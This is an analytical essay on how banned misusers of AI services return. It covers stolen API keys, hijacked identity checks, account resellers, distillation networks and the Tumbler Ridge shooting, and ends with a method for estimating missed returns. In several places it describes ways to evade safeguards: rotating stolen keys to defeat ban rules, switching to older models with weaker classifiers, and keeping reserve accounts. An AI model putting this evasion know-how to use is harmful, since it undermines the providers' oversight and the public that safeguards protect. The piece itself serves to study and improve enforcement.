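The political hacker rotated among several keys, which made detection harder because the harmful traffic blended in with the key owners' ordinary work. This could also defeat a ban rule based on the share of flagged requests. The campaign lasted about as long as the hypothetical developer would have to correct a problem, and in that time the hacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

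Testers can't lawfully steal a key, so the developer would need experts to estimate how quickly a thief can switch to the next one. In Anthropic's account of the attacks on AI companies, the group automatically switched from its own keys to a victim's whenever it stole them.

Criminals can take over identity checks in a similar way. The same group sent victims to imitation websites that passed them through a company's genuine check, then used the verified sessions themselves. The company would have had the victim's ID on file instead of the ID of the person using the session.

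### Resellers and their customers

A stolen key lets a second person use an account, and a reseller can put many people behind one. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the research aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

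Banning such an account can interrupt a dozen people's work, but each of them loses only the time it takes to find another reseller. The operator logged in through internet connections shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so the earlier ban had evidently not shut down the network.

The virology platform is the closest thing to a published measure of how quickly banned users return in dangerous biology. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The investigation led to the platform, which gave dozens of researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer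 subscriptions under new identities.

The researchers themselves may have lost even less time. Anthropic reports that they kept using its models through partners with a no-retention arrangement, under which the company keeps no record of the conversations. Claude later helped edit the results of the chikungunya research. The operator also began sending sensitive questions to other companies' models with looser safeguards, so part of the risk moved to those models.

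These people were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm. They also aren't the novices described in the example safety case, though a novice could buy from a reseller without any special skill.

Restricting the model itself worked better in another of Anthropic's biology cases. A researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, and it later banned the account. A developer that checks its estimate after release should include its older models, because people will look for the one with the weakest safeguards.

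### Account networks for copying a model

The largest networks serve companies that want to copy Claude through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic forbids competitors from using Claude for it without permission. Anthropic first disclosed such campaigns in February 2026, including the network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. It has since attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. Anthropic has the account records, though it also has a commercial interest in making these accusations.

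The last column of the table is calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Lab | Accounts | Requests or exchanges | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | One day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Ten days | About 6 |

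An account that sends 860 requests a day stands out, but an ordinary user might send six. A company that judged each of Moonshot's accounts separately might see nothing wrong with the number of requests each one sent. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correct ban of one of these accounts didn't correspond to a single customer.

Alibaba's quick return shows how little a ban can delay an attacker who has prepared for it. An attacker who keeps a reserve of accounts has already spent the time setting them up, and loses almost none when the ban comes.

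Anthropic now tries to trace a network of accounts to the organisation behind it instead of banning the accounts one by one. It can also require an identity check when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

Other companies face the same problem. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has warned about distillation since early 2025, and Google published a report on it in 2026. When Fable's cyber safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempts, Zhipu switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's model.

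### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Nobody has reported that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had stolen keys or a network of accounts. According to CP24 (2026), on 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school, before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered whether to tell the police. They decided against it because they saw no credible and imminent planning. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had debated the question.

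That decision is now in dispute. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), one victim's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". Both versions could be true, since an automated system can flag planning that a reviewer doesn't find credible. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued against reporting too readily, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reports raise privacy concerns.

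Soon after OpenAI banned her account, the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened or switched to a second one and used it for eight months to discuss violence, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026). The article cites three unnamed sources and chat records that its reporter reviewed. OpenAI has confirmed that the second account existed but hasn't described its contents, and it didn't answer the magazine's questions.

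OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it missed her second account. O’Leary wrote that the company discovered the account only after her name became public. This suggests that something in the account could be linked to her once OpenAI knew who to look for. An identity check on both accounts might have linked them sooner.

A short return time was therefore only part of the failure. In the hypothetical developer's calculation, one ban adds one return time, and both ten minutes and two weeks are short compared with eight months. If OpenAI had recognised her and banned her again every week, she would have lost more than thirty accounts, however easily she returned. So the developer also needs to know how long the new account lasts.

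The uplift model also fits this case badly because it counts only the time an assistant saves. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT deepened the attacker's fixation on violence, which OpenAI denies. Even if the plaintiffs are right, the model would not count this harm. It would also leave out any benefit from a report to the police, which might have mattered much more than a second ban. It is uncertain whether a report would have prevented the attack, because according to Castanet, police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns.

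### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for telling the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can report them. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. Some of this work began months before her letter, so the shooting wasn't its only cause.

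She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, regular reviews of the thresholds for detecting violence, and better detection of banned users who return, with priority for the most dangerous. These changes are sensible, but the letter includes no figures for how often the old system recognised returning users, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new one works better.

Canada's AI minister also asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year and decide which ones the police should see (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Engadget couldn't establish whether the company had agreed (*Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*). British Columbia's premier argued that AI companies shouldn't set their own reporting thresholds and called for a national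 minimum. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police (Fortune, 2026).

### The misuse that nobody reports

Companies can report only the misuse they know about. Three of the five misusers in the table (60%) came back, but this rate shouldn't be applied to banned users in general, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and describes them as untypical. Operators of large networks have money and customers to return for, so they probably come back more often than discouraged amateurs.

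The bias also works in the other direction, because threat reports omit banned users who return without raising flags. OpenAI learned of the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case because its owner had committed a notorious crime. If she had given up her plans, the company might still count her ban as a success.

Some detections depend on outsiders. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an investigative group. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have been useful for weapons. A search like this is better evidence than a collection of striking cases because the company chooses the period before it knows what it will find. However, it still misses users the company can't link to those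 institutions.

The developer can estimate how many returning users it misses by banning testers and having them come back without telling the enforcement team. Suppose it does this with 50 testers, and the team recognises 10 of them within a month. If the team also recognises 30 real misusers who returned, the true number of returning misusers is probably nearer 150. The hypothetical developer already pays a red team to keep working after release, so this would take little extra effort. The estimate would be too low if real misusers hide better than testers, and those who use stolen keys almost certainly do.
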